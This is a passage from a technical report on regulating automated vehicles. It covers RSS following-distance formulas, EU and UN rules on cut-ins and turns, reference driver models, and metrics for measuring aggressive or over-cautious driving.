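| 1.0 | 6 | 8 | 36.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 27.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 22.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 13.7 | 0.7 |

A short distance can be legitimate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect robotic cars to respond faster and brake better than typical human drivers, and they would allow different values for wet or icy roads. But someone has to check each value. If the vehicle ahead of the car at 22 metres brakes at 9 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the car can hit it at about 21 km/h.

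A safe distance prevents a collision only if the rear car responds properly when the gap becomes too short, so RSS also prescribes that response. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than *a*. After that, it must brake by at least *b* until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front. The car starts at a safe distance, any collision must come after the distance becomes unsafe, and the required response from that moment prevents the collision. The proof holds only while the front car brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse.

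The formula also requires *b* to be no greater than *c*. If the rear car can brake harder than the front one, the two may come closest while both are still moving, and comparing their stopping points would miss that.

### The other RSS rules

The following distance makes precise one of five common-sense rules. In full, they tell a driver:

1. not to hit anyone from behind
2. not to cut in recklessly
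3. to treat right of way as something others give, never as something to take
4. to be careful where visibility is limited
5. to avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another.

RSS also defines a safe sideways distance to cover cutting in. It assumes two cars drift towards each other during the response time and then correct. If each drifts with a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² for one second and corrects at 0.8 m/s², each moves 12.5 centimetres, so they need 25 centimetres between them plus a small margin for normal wobble. For cars heading towards each other in one lane, the safe distance is the sum of both stopping distances, and RSS assumes the car on the wrong side brakes harder.

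A situation counts as dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways. The required response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. When a car closes in on another from behind in the same lane, the rear car must brake. When a car alongside another swerves towards it, the swerving car must stop moving sideways, and if it doesn't, it is responsible for the crash. The other car must still brake or steer away if it can do so without endangering anyone else.

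RSS allows some assertive driving at junctions. A car without priority may pull out as long as the car with priority can stop in time, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call crucial in dense traffic. They argue that a careful car can still affect others, because one that changed lanes only into gaps so large that nobody behind had to adjust would block traffic in most cities. Both RSS and the draft UN guidance on disruption allow a car to make other drivers slow down sometimes, but only RSS limits how hard they may have to brake.

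### Assumptions about other people

Every version of these formulas needs an assumption about what other road users might do. Assuming the worst that physics allows gives unreasonably long distances. If the front car could stop instantly, the cautious driver in the example would need a gap of 81.5 metres, the same as for a stationary vehicle. Elli and Weast (2021), in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements*, make the same point with a racing car that brakes at four times the acceleration of gravity, which a careful driver does not plan for on an ordinary commute.

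IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses this problem by listing the behaviours of other road users that a safety model must make assumptions about. The list covers common situations, such as following a car, meeting oncoming traffic or passing a place where a pedestrian may be hidden. It includes how hard the vehicle ahead may brake, how fast another road user may be going and how long others take to respond. The standard does not set the values. A maker that assumes braking of 6 m/s² and one that assumes 8 m/s² could both comply, even though their required gaps in the table above differ by more than 8 metres. A regulator can still use the list to ask a maker for its value for each item and check that none is missing.

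How unlikely a braking event to allow for is a matter of judgement. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a report from the European Commission's research centre, describes a continuum from braking that fits the traffic, through sudden braking that is unreasonable but fairly likely, to a driver who cuts in on a clear, fast road and immediately brakes fully.

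EU law settles one of these values. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires an ADS to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in, so a maker can't assume gentle braking. If a good car can brake at 10 m/s² on a dry road, the bolder of the two example cars needs a gap of 27 metres instead of 22.

### The EU rule on cutting in

When another vehicle does cut in, the gap can be too short for any braking to help, so the law has to separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. The EU regulation does this with time to collision (TTC), the seconds until two road users would meet if both kept their present speed and path. The ADS must avoid the crash if the TTC at the moment of the cut-in is at least:

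relative speed / (2 × braking) + 0.1 s + half the braking build-up time

The first term of the formula comes from the average closing speed. A car that brakes steadily until it matches the other vehicle's speed closes on it, on average, at half the initial speed difference. The car also needs 0.1 seconds to start braking. It then loses half of the time the brakes take to build up to full force, because they are on average only half as effective during that time.

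For an ordinary vehicle, the regulation assumes braking of 6 m/s² that takes 0.3 seconds to build up. At a relative speed of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the threshold is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, which matches the regulation's table. The gap at that moment is about 27 metres.

A shuttle with standing or unbelted passengers must brake more gently, at 2.4 m/s², so its threshold at the same speed is 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres. This protects the people on board, but it also means the shuttle need not avoid many cut-ins that a car would have to avoid. For pedestrians and cyclists in other scenarios, the regulation requires 6 m/s² from the shuttle too.

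Timing starts when the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane, and the rule applies only if the vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. Elli and Weast, who worked for Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, objected to the 30-centimetre trigger in the 2021 draft. A car that also tracks how fast its neighbour is moving sideways can recognise a cut-in much earlier, but the rule gives no incentive for doing so. Raiyn (2025) notes in *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* that TTC assumes constant speeds, so it misjudges a driver who swerves in and brakes.

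The threshold also rises with speed, so the rule excuses more collisions when a car drives faster, even if its own speed created the danger. Suppose a car passes a stationary queue in the next lane. At 30 km/h, it must avoid any vehicle that pulls out at least 8 metres ahead, but at 60 km/h it must avoid only those that pull out at least 27 metres ahead. The rule measures how well a car handles an emergency, so a regulator who wants to limit the speed past the queue needs a separate requirement.

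### A cap on what a turning car may impose

The rules for turning and crossing instead limit how hard the automated car may make other people brake, which makes them the EU's most direct control on aggressive driving. The regulation assumes that a driver with priority reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s², about half the deceleration expected of the ADS in an emergency.

As printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), the threshold for crossing the path of such a driver is:

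other driver's speed / (2 × 3 m/s²) + 1.5 s

This is the shortest allowed time between the other driver and the point where the paths cross. Multiplying it by that driver's speed gives the exact distance the driver needs to react and stop completely. If the driver is at least that far away when the ADS pulls out, they can avoid a crash with an ordinary, fairly gentle stop, even if the ADS breaks down halfway through the turn.

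In the left turn from the previous sections, the oncoming car travels at 50 km/h and the turn takes four seconds. The threshold is 13.9 / 6 + 1.5 = 3.8 seconds, or 53 metres. The 70-metre gap is well above it, and the 56-metre gap is just above it. The cap still allows a fairly aggressive turn. At exactly 53 metres, an oncoming driver who did not slow down would arrive about 0.2 seconds too early and hit the turning car. To pass two seconds behind it instead, the driver would have to brake at 3 m/s² almost to a standstill.

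The threshold is meant as an exception. The English text first says that priority traffic "should not have to decelerate", then lets a car that crosses oncoming traffic use the threshold only "if justified by the traffic density". The Hungarian edition is firmer and does not let the car force priority traffic to slow down. Neither version defines how dense the traffic has to be, so a manufacturer could argue that a city street at any busy hour qualifies.

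A larger uncertainty is when the check ends. The TTC must "never" fall below the threshold, but the regulation does not say over what period. Elli and Weast apply the requirement when the car decides to go, which gives 53 metres. If it applies until the car has cleared the crossing point, the oncoming driver must still be 3.8 seconds away after the four-second turn, so the gap at the start has to be 7.8 seconds, or about 109 metres. The 70-metre turn passes under the first reading but is about 39 metres short under the second. The derivation favours the shorter distance, since a stopping distance matters most when the other driver first has a reason to stop. But Ciuffo and colleagues offer no guidance on this part of the regulation, so each approval authority has to decide for itself.

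### How the numbers changed between draft and law

The 2021 draft required a flat four seconds at every speed. Elli and Weast argued that this was too cautious in town and could be too short on fast roads, where stopping takes longer. They derived a replacement from RSS, and the adopted threshold has the same form but different values. Elli and Weast illustrated their proposal with braking of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 1 second, while the law uses 3 m/s² and 1.5 seconds.

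| Oncoming speed | Draft, 4 s | Elli and Weast's example | Adopted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 33 m | 14 m | 24 m |
| 50 km/h | 56 m | 30 m | 53 m |
| 70 km/h | 78 m | 51 m | 92 m |

The regulator thus adopted the industry's formula but chose considerably more cautious parameters. Above 54 km/h, the adopted rule is stricter than the draft that Elli and Weast objected to.

For a car that turns into a lane ahead of approaching traffic, the threshold is (own speed + other driver's speed) / (2 × 3 m/s²) + 1.5 seconds. The speeds are added because the two cars' braking distances differ by the difference of their squared speeds divided by twice the deceleration, and dividing this by the closing speed leaves the sum of the speeds over twice the deceleration. Multiplying the threshold by the closing speed gives the required gap in metres, which shrinks as the merging car speeds up because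 the closing speed falls.

If the ADS joins at 20 km/h ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the threshold is 4.7 seconds, which is a gap of about 39 metres at a closing speed of 30 km/h. Elli and Weast had complained that the draft's 33 metres for a lane change at these speeds would take up a third of a city block.

This formula has a serious defect in that it allows any gap, even two metres, when both cars travel at the same speed, because the TTC is then infinite. Elli and Weast criticised the draft's fixed TTC for this, but their own version has the same problem. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 21 metres before braking, and would hit a car that had cut in two metres ahead and then braked. The general duty to keep appropriate distances still applies, but it doesn't include a number. A minimum time gap would fix this, and the draft set one of one second for lane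 changes.

### Reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, where the car drives itself on a motorway and a human must be ready to take over. It uses both formulas, which separate acceptable gaps from unacceptable ones, and a reference driver model, which simulates a driver's whole response.

Its simple threshold for cut-ins, relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds, resembles the EU's. At a relative speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.74 seconds, a tenth of a second more lenient than the EU rule.

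The regulation's competent-and-careful driver model, which came from Japan, behaves more like a person. Once another car begins to leave its lane, the model takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The model reacts much more slowly than the EU expects of an ADS, but brakes harder.

The third yardstick, the Fuzzy Safety Model, starts braking before there is an emergency. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model computes two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score rises when the car could no longer stop in time if the other vehicle braked hard. The critical score rises when the two vehicles are already heading for a collision at their present accelerations. While the critical score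 is zero, braking equals the proactive score times a comfortable limit. As the critical score rises above zero, braking increases from the comfortable limit towards the maximum. With a comfortable limit of 4 m/s² and a maximum of 6 m/s², for example, a proactive score of 0.5 leads to braking of 2 m/s² if the critical score is zero, and a critical score of 0.5 leads to 5 m/s². The model then applies a reaction delay and limits how fast the braking can build up.

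RSS, by contrast, requires braking at no less than a set rate as soon as the response time ends, even if the gap is only slightly too short. The graded response is closer to how people drive. It also suits a regulator who wants vehicles to anticipate, because a driver that slows gently and early is less likely to need hard braking later.

Xiao and colleagues compared three of these benchmarks on the same simulated crashes. They trained an attacking car to cause collisions with a learned driving policy, then replayed every crash with the attacker's path unchanged and a reference driver in place of the policy. If the reference driver avoided the collision, they attributed the crash to the policy. They also replayed crashes generated by other methods, including a rule-based attacker.

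| Crashes from | Fuzzy Safety Model avoids | Japanese model avoids | RSS avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker, city streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Trained attacker, Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Trained attacker, German roundabouts | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |
| Rule-based attacker, city streets | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |

On the city streets, all three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of the trained attacker's crashes, and all three failed to avoid 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, the judgment of the policy depends on which reference driver is used. A maker could call about 20% of all the crashes unavoidable under the Japanese model, but only 3% under RSS.

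The order reverses with the rule-based attacker, however, and the Japanese model avoids more than twice as many crashes as RSS. That attacker moved in physically implausible ways almost three quarters of the time, so the result is weak evidence about real traffic, but it does show that a regulator can't rank the models by strictness once and choose the top one.

The trained attacker's crashes do not represent ordinary driving either, because Xiao and colleagues designed it to produce avoidable ones. The three reference drivers can brake but cannot steer around a danger, which probably explains part of their poor results at roundabouts, where vehicles often meet from the side. The experiment also included no pedestrians or cyclists. The models from a motorway regulation therefore cover only part of an ADS's task in a city.

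### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo has built its own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), which represents a sober person who never looks away. Its response time varies with the situation, unlike a fixed delay of 0.75 seconds. The model starts to respond when events depart from what the driver expected, so it reacts sooner to a car that shoots out of a side street than to one that drifts slowly across a line.

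In 2022, Waymo's researchers put the NIEON driver model into reconstructions of fatal crashes from Arizona, in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's automated driving system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The set was small, so the difference in prevented crashes comes from only a few cases.

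NIEON is a demanding benchmark, since no human driver is attentive all the time, but the company developed both the benchmark and the software that beat it. Like any comparison that starts once an emergency has begun, the test also does not assess how fast the car was going when it entered the emergency.

### Objections and replies

Critics expect worst-case formulas to make cars overly cautious. At 72 km/h, a gap of 56.5 metres leaves room for other drivers to move in, and each time one does, the automated car has to drop back again. Part of this caution comes from combining unlikely events. The cautious example assumes that the rear car is accelerating just as the front car brakes as hard as it can, and leaving out the acceleration would shorten the distance by 11.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the parameters exist to balance safety against excessive caution, and that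 a regulator can set them to reasonable values. That is fair, but the proof of safety is then only as good as those values, and more real drivers will break the assumptions behind a shorter distance.

The formulas take speeds and distances as given, but a car has to measure them and can get them wrong. If the front car in the cautious example is travelling at 18 metres per second when the sensors measure 20, the safe distance is almost 5 metres longer than the car calculates. If the sensors miss the vehicle, the car won't apply the formula to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object, and estimate that developers could then validate perception on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The estimate relies on the systems failing independently, but fog or low sun might make them fail together.

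For a regulator the problem is smaller, because a test track can measure the true gap with its own instruments, and a car that misjudges distances will fail the test. Measuring the gap independently also makes the formulas usable for end-to-end models. But a test covers only the situations it includes, and the RSS proof holds only for a car that responds correctly every time.

RSS is also meant to guarantee that a car will not cause a crash, which is easier than guaranteeing that it will not be in one. Its second guarantee, that there would be no crashes if everyone followed the rules, does not cover real roads, where many people don't. The duty to avoid a crash that someone else has started can prevent some of these crashes, but it applies only when the car has a safe escape at that moment, which often depends on its earlier speed.

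Under the EU rule on hidden pedestrians, for example, an ADS need only slow by 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. In the previous section's example, a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h beside parked vehicles. With the reaction and braking that the cut-in rule assumes, the car would hit the pedestrian at about 27 km/h and still comply. From 30 km/h, it would stop after 8 metres. Only the general duty to anticipate, which tests may miss, requires the car to slow down before the pedestrian appears.

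The EU has since set a stricter rule for automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) requires the car to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path, and drops the exception based on the cut-in formula. This duty is realistic in a car park, where the regulation caps speed at 30 km/h and the maker can set a much lower limit, but no car could meet it on a city street at 50 km/h.

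There is still a risk that companies choose the parameters by which regulators judge them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves argue that regulation should fix these values, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other. EU law only partly fixes them. A manufacturer may depart from the parameters for turning and cutting in if it documents its own assumptions, shows that they leave no unreasonable risk and supports them with data from vehicles in use. Few such data exist before the first approval. For valet parking, the manufacturer sets its own safety distance.

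Some flexibility is reasonable, since a light shuttle and a loaded lorry don't brake alike. An authority can still keep control by measuring each vehicle's response time and braking on a wet and a dry track. How hard other people may have to brake for the car is a decision about how to share the road, so the authority can fix that value for all makers, as the EU did when it halved the braking in Elli and Weast's example.

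## Measuring driving style and aggressiveness

A learned policy can respect every minimum gap and still drive aggressively, for example by keeping exactly the minimum gap all day. Driving style appears only in the pattern of many manoeuvres, so a regulator that wants to limit aggressiveness has to choose which quantities to record, specify how to calculate them and decide which patterns are acceptable.

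### What to record

| Quantity | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Speed over the limit | Speed minus the posted limit, with the share of distance driven above it | Legal speeds that are too fast for the conditions |
| Time headway | Gap to the vehicle ahead, divided by the car's own speed | Whether the vehicle ahead is slowing |
| Accepted gap | Distance or time to the next vehicle when the car commits to a turn, merge or lane change | The gaps the car refused |
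| Lateral clearance | Smallest sideways distance while passing | How fast the car passes |
| Lane-change rate | Lane changes per kilometre or hour | How closely the car cuts in |
| Acceleration | Change in speed per second; sideways, speed squared divided by the radius of the bend | The reason for the manoeuvre |
| Jerk | Change in acceleration per second | Any effect outside the car |
| Imposed braking or waiting | Another road user's deceleration or delay, minus what it would have been without the car | Nothing important, but it needs an estimate of what would have happened |

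Headway depends on which points on the two cars it is measured between. A car 20 metres behind another at 72 km/h has a headway of 1.0 second measured from its front bumper to the other car's rear bumper, but 1.25 seconds measured from front to front if the leading car is 5 metres long. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives headway as a distance, which has little meaning until it is divided by speed.

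Averaging over a whole drive can obscure a brief spell of harsh driving. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) measures smoothness by root-mean-square jerk, the square root of the average squared jerk over the drive. On a ten-minute drive with a steady jerk of 0.5 m/s³, one second at 10 m/s³, as in an emergency stop, raises the result only to about 0.65 m/s³. *Learning the Pareto Space* instead flags every moment when jerk exceeds 2.5 m/s³, which would catch the stop.

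Measures of lane changing need similar care. *Transfusor* (2023) grades the aggressiveness of a lane change by dividing the car's average sideways speed by its average forward speed. A car that moves 3.5 metres sideways in five seconds scores 0.02 at 108 km/h but 0.07 at 36 km/h, so the same gentle move scores about three times as high in slow traffic. Counting lane changes may be more useful. *A car-following framework for traffic instability and lane changes* (2025) simulates an aggressive driver who changes lanes about 12 times in 500 seconds, compared with 3 times for an ordinary driver. The aggressive driver gained hardly any distance.

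Imposed braking comes closest to what aggressiveness means, but it is the hardest quantity to measure. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses a simple measure, the speed a vehicle loses in the two seconds after another cuts in ahead of it. When human drivers cut in ahead of Waymo's cars, the cars' median loss was 2.4 km/h, a mild deceleration of about 0.34 m/s². An inspector could use the same measure for human drivers when an autonomous vehicle cuts in ahead of them. Some of those drivers would have slowed anyway, for a red light for example, so the inspector would also need figures for similar drivers whom nobody cut in front of.

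Many researchers measure aggressiveness just by counting harsh events, but they disagree about what counts as harsh. *Extracting useful information from connected vehicle data* (2018) reports a threshold range of 0.85 to 1.10 m/s² for aggressive city driving. *Analyzing Highly Volatile Driving Trips Taken by Alternative Fuel Vehicles* (2018) cites 1.47 m/s² for aggressive and 2.28 m/s² for extremely aggressive driving. *Potentially Inappropriate Medication Use and Hard Braking Events in Older Drivers* starts counting at 0.4 g, or 3.9 m/s². Braking at 2.5 m/s² is therefore extremely aggressive by the second paper's threshold but too gentle to count under the third's.

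### Comfort and danger

Acceleration and jerk describe what people inside the car feel. Suppose an automated car and a human driver are travelling at 50 km/h in neighbouring lanes, and the automated car moves smoothly into the human's lane 5 metres ahead. Its passengers notice nothing, but the human has to drop back about 16 metres to recover a headway of 1.5 seconds. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² for a child who runs into the road scores badly on comfort, even though braking was the right decision. A requirement that counts hard braking has to account for why the car braked and whether it could have slowed earlier.

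To protect passengers who could fall, the European Commission's 2022 regulation limits vehicles meant for standing or unrestrained passengers to a combined horizontal acceleration of 2.4 m/s² and a jerk of 5 m/s³. The limits apply where no specific traffic rule does, and the vehicle may exceed them in an emergency. Combined acceleration is the square root of the sum of the squares of the forward and sideways accelerations. A shuttle that brakes at 2.0 m/s² while cornering at 1.5 m/s² therefore reaches 2.5 m/s² and breaks the limit, although each acceleration alone is below it. Under the jerk limit, braking takes at least about half a second to reach 2.4 m/s², which gives standing passengers a moment to tighten their grip.

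A separate limit applies when a vehicle stops because, for example, part of its system has failed. The ADS must aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², though it may brake harder if the failure is severe. Stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The limit also gives drivers behind more time to react than an emergency stop would. The European Commission's 2026 amendment left all these figures unchanged.

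None of the figures limits how hard anyone else must brake, and the first two do not apply to a robotaxi whose passengers wear seat belts. Gentle driving can also be worse for others. A shuttle crossing 12 metres of road from a standstill takes about 3.2 seconds at 2.4 m/s² but 4.5 seconds at half that rate, so accelerating more gently keeps it in the path of oncoming traffic for longer. EU law caps the braking that a vehicle may impose on others at turns and crossings, but otherwise covers aggressiveness towards others mainly through the general duties to keep appropriate distances and avoid disrupting traffic.

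### Links to crashes

For *Do elevated gravitational-force events while driving predict crashes and near crashes?*, Simons-Morton, Zhang and colleagues put accelerometers and cameras in the cars of 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia for 18 months. The rate of hard braking, sharp turns and similar events had a correlation of 0.60 with the rate of crashes and near crashes, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in that rate. Scientific American's *New Driver Style Predicts Crash Risk* reports that the rate of hard braking and similar events ranged from almost zero to 50 per 100 miles, and that the group had 37 impacts and 242 near misses. Part of the correlation may arise simply because a near miss usually involves hard braking or swerving.

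Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared roads instead of drivers. They matched ten years of police-reported crashes with hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. After adjusting for road type, ramps and number of lanes, they found more crashes where drivers braked hard more often. Twice the hard-braking rate was associated with 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California, assuming their model uses natural logarithms. The result helps road authorities find dangerous junctions, but it does not show that a vehicle that brakes hard more often than others on the same road is more likely to crash.

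Both studies also concern human drivers, who often brake hard because they noticed something late. A learned policy may brake hard for other reasons, such as a false detection, so a regulator can't assume that the same event rate means the same risk.

How a car's driving is rated can depend on which measure is used. In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) applied 33 published measures, in 51 variants, including headway, jerk, time to collision and an index of aggressive driving, to the same recordings of cars following other cars. Agreement between pairs of measures averaged 0.65, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), even though the recordings covered straight roads with no pedestrians, about the simplest traffic there is. A manufacturer allowed to choose its own measure can therefore probably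 find one that favours its car.

### What people perceive as aggressive

People seem to recognise an aggressive style most easily when someone else is at risk. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), participants experienced a calm and a dynamic automated style, each with and without a pedestrian crossing the road. Every participant identified the style correctly when the pedestrian was present. They had sampled both styles beforehand, which made the task easier than judging an unfamiliar car.

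Other drivers' reactions can hide a vehicle's aggressiveness from the usual measures, such as time to collision (TTC). In the roundabout experiment in *Evaluation of Infrastructure-based Warning System on Driving Behaviors* (2023), drivers perceived much more risk when another vehicle behaved more aggressively. Its aggressiveness accounted for about 74% of the variation in perceived risk that other factors did not explain. But the drivers also braked harder, which kept TTC much the same, so an inspector who looked only at TTC would have missed the difference in aggressiveness.

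A better measure in such cases is the deceleration another driver needs to avoid a crash, which is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 20 metres, the driver needs to brake at 2.5 m/s². In the roundabout experiment, the peak required deceleration was higher with the most aggressive vehicle than with a moderately aggressive one.

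Unpredictability also affects how people judge a car. One that keeps starting and stopping can seem threatening even if it is timid on average. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), people who merged near automated vehicles described some of them as aggressive or hard to read. One participant complained that the automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

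Headway may matter less to perceived driving style than expected. *MAVERIC* (2023) trained a model that places driving styles on a numerical map, with one direction representing aggressiveness. Neither the smallest following distance nor the time spent in the left lane changed significantly along that direction. The result for following distance may reflect the fact that the smallest distance is measured at a single moment of a drive. Even so, a regulator should not use headway as the only measure of aggressiveness.

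### Limits on a whole distribution

Risky events tend to cluster in a minority of trips. In a trial with teenage drivers, *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, 78% of about 160,000 trips had no risky event, while the remaining trips had almost three each on average. A regulator that limited only the average across all trips would learn little about those remaining trips. A limit that no trip may break would be too strict, because even a careful driver sometimes has to brake hard or finds another car suddenly close in front.

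A regulator can instead set a typical value and limit how often the car may depart from it. Suppose two fleets drive on main city roads, and each fleet's headways follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 2.0 seconds. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.5 seconds in fleet A and 0.7 seconds in fleet B. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses fleet A's average and standard deviation to represent a conservative style.

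| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Average and median headway | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Following time below 1.0 s | 2.3% | 7.7% |
| Following time below 0.6 s | 0.26% | 2.3% |
| Seconds below 0.6 s in each hour of following | 9 | 82 |

A typical human driver takes more than 0.6 seconds to begin braking. Fleet B spends about nine times as long as fleet A with a gap shorter than that, although the two fleets have the same average and median gaps. A rule could require a median of at least 1.5 seconds and no more than 1% of following time below 0.6 seconds, which fleet A would pass and fleet B would fail. An upper limit on the median, perhaps 2.5 seconds, would stop a maker from meeting the rule with a car that stays so far back that it holds up the traffic behind it.

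The same form works for behaviour towards others. For example, an authority could require that no more than one merge in 1,000 makes another driver brake harder than 3 m/s², the figure the EU already uses for turns and crossings. Even if no merge causes hard braking, the authority needs about 3,000 independent merges to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Collecting that many is feasible in simulation or with a fleet already on the road, but not on a test track.

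Both the typical gap and the share of very short gaps matter when measuring cut-ins, because a shorter typical gap does not always mean more very short ones. Alhuraish and colleagues compared 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles in the same traffic. The median gap was 7.6 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 9.6 metres ahead of the others, but gaps under 5 metres were less common ahead of the Waymo car (9.1%, compared with 14.4%).

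These cut-ins also complicate a headway limit, because they leave the automated car with short headways that it did not cause. A fair rule would give the car a few seconds to drop back before its headway counts. The grace period has to be short, or frequent cut-ins on a busy journey could excuse the car for following closely much of the way.

Liu and colleagues come close to a distribution-based test by reporting the share of runs in each grade, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. Autoware over-reacted to 81% of cut-ins. However, when a vehicle travelling in the same direction drifted into Autoware's lane, Autoware's first response was aggressive in 51% of runs, ultra-conservative in 32% and normal in none. Averaging those runs could have made the response look normal.

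One study used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to rank the difficulty of cut-in tests by how hard human drivers brake. It rates a test as medium-risk if it requires braking that only the hardest-braking 1% to 10% of drivers used. A regulator could use the same scale to require that an automated car rarely force other people to brake harder than nine out of ten drivers normally do.

### Road types, local habits and gaming

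Regulators have to set any such limit separately for each type of road. In Li and colleagues' data, Californian drivers braked hard about 0.03 times per mile on local roads but 0.003 times on motorways. If a fleet with these rates went from driving half its miles on motorways to driving 90% of them there, its overall rate would fall by about two thirds without any change in how it drives. Hard-braking rates also vary with road layout within a city. *The Harsh Truth* (2026), which maps 3.4 million harsh events on Milan's streets, cites earlier findings that drivers brake hard more often on two-lane roads than on single-lane ones, and less often on quiet residential streets.

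Local habits are harder to deal with. Li and colleagues report ten times as much hard braking per mile in California as in Virginia on highways with ordinary junctions. A car tuned to one region's traffic could seem pushy or obstructive in another, and under the draft UN guidance makers should account for national differences. But a regulator that copies local behaviour also copies its bad habits. Suppose a rule sets an automated car's minimum headway at the 10th percentile for local drivers. If the standard deviation is 0.5 seconds, the limit is 1.36 seconds where the average headway is 2 seconds, but 0.36 seconds where the average is 1 second, which is too short for careful driving.

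A sensible compromise would set the typical value to match careful local drivers, so that the car fits in. It would set the limit on extreme values using reaction times and braking distances, which don't depend on local custom.

Makers may also optimise for the measure instead of the behaviour. If an authority counts braking above 3.9 m/s², a developer can add that count to the reward and train a policy that often brakes at 3.8 m/s². The policy might also learn to brake too gently when it needs to stop quickly. Limits at several levels of braking make it harder to stay just below a threshold, and collision tests can reveal braking that is too gentle. An authority can also measure the effects on other vehicles with its own roadside cameras, so that the result does not depend on the maker's choice of filter or definition. Where a car offers selectable driving profiles, each profile has to meet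 the limits, because a cautious default could otherwise offset a more aggressive alternative in the fleet's figures.

### Evidence on over-cautious driving

Other drivers often run into automated cars from behind, which critics take as a sign that these cars brake too much. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a 2017 analysis of early Californian crash reports, which found mostly rear-end collisions in which another driver struck a stopped or almost stopped automated car. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated and driver-assisted vehicles were more often slowing down just before the crash, but almost half of them had only driver assistance.

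Jang's own analysis of US federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front only about 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the ratio is 1. The ratio doesn't measure how often other vehicles hit the automated cars per mile, so it can't establish that they brake excessively. Suppose human-driven cars strike others 100 times and are struck 100 times over some distance. Over the same distance, an automated fleet that strikes others 12 times and is struck 100 times has a ratio of 0.12. A fleet that strikes others 6 times and is struck 50 times has the same ratio, but it is struck half as often as the human-driven cars.

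Jang found no sign that the automated vehicles braked abruptly, since they were stationary in 52% of the crashes in which they were hit from behind, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. This check is weak, because a car that brakes abruptly may well be hit while still moving. A better check would combine the number of rear impacts per mile with the car's deceleration in the seconds before each impact and the reason it braked.

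The automated vehicle was stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. It may have been waiting properly, or it may have stopped where others had to squeeze past, and the percentages alone don't show which.

Simulated tests by Liu and colleagues give more direct evidence of obstruction. Autoware waited several seconds before moving off in 71% of cases after a pedestrian had cleared a crossing, and it kept an overly cautious distance in every run of steady car-following. It was still unsafe, failing 8 of the 14 basic driving tasks and hitting a pedestrian who crossed away from a marked crossing in 79% of cases.

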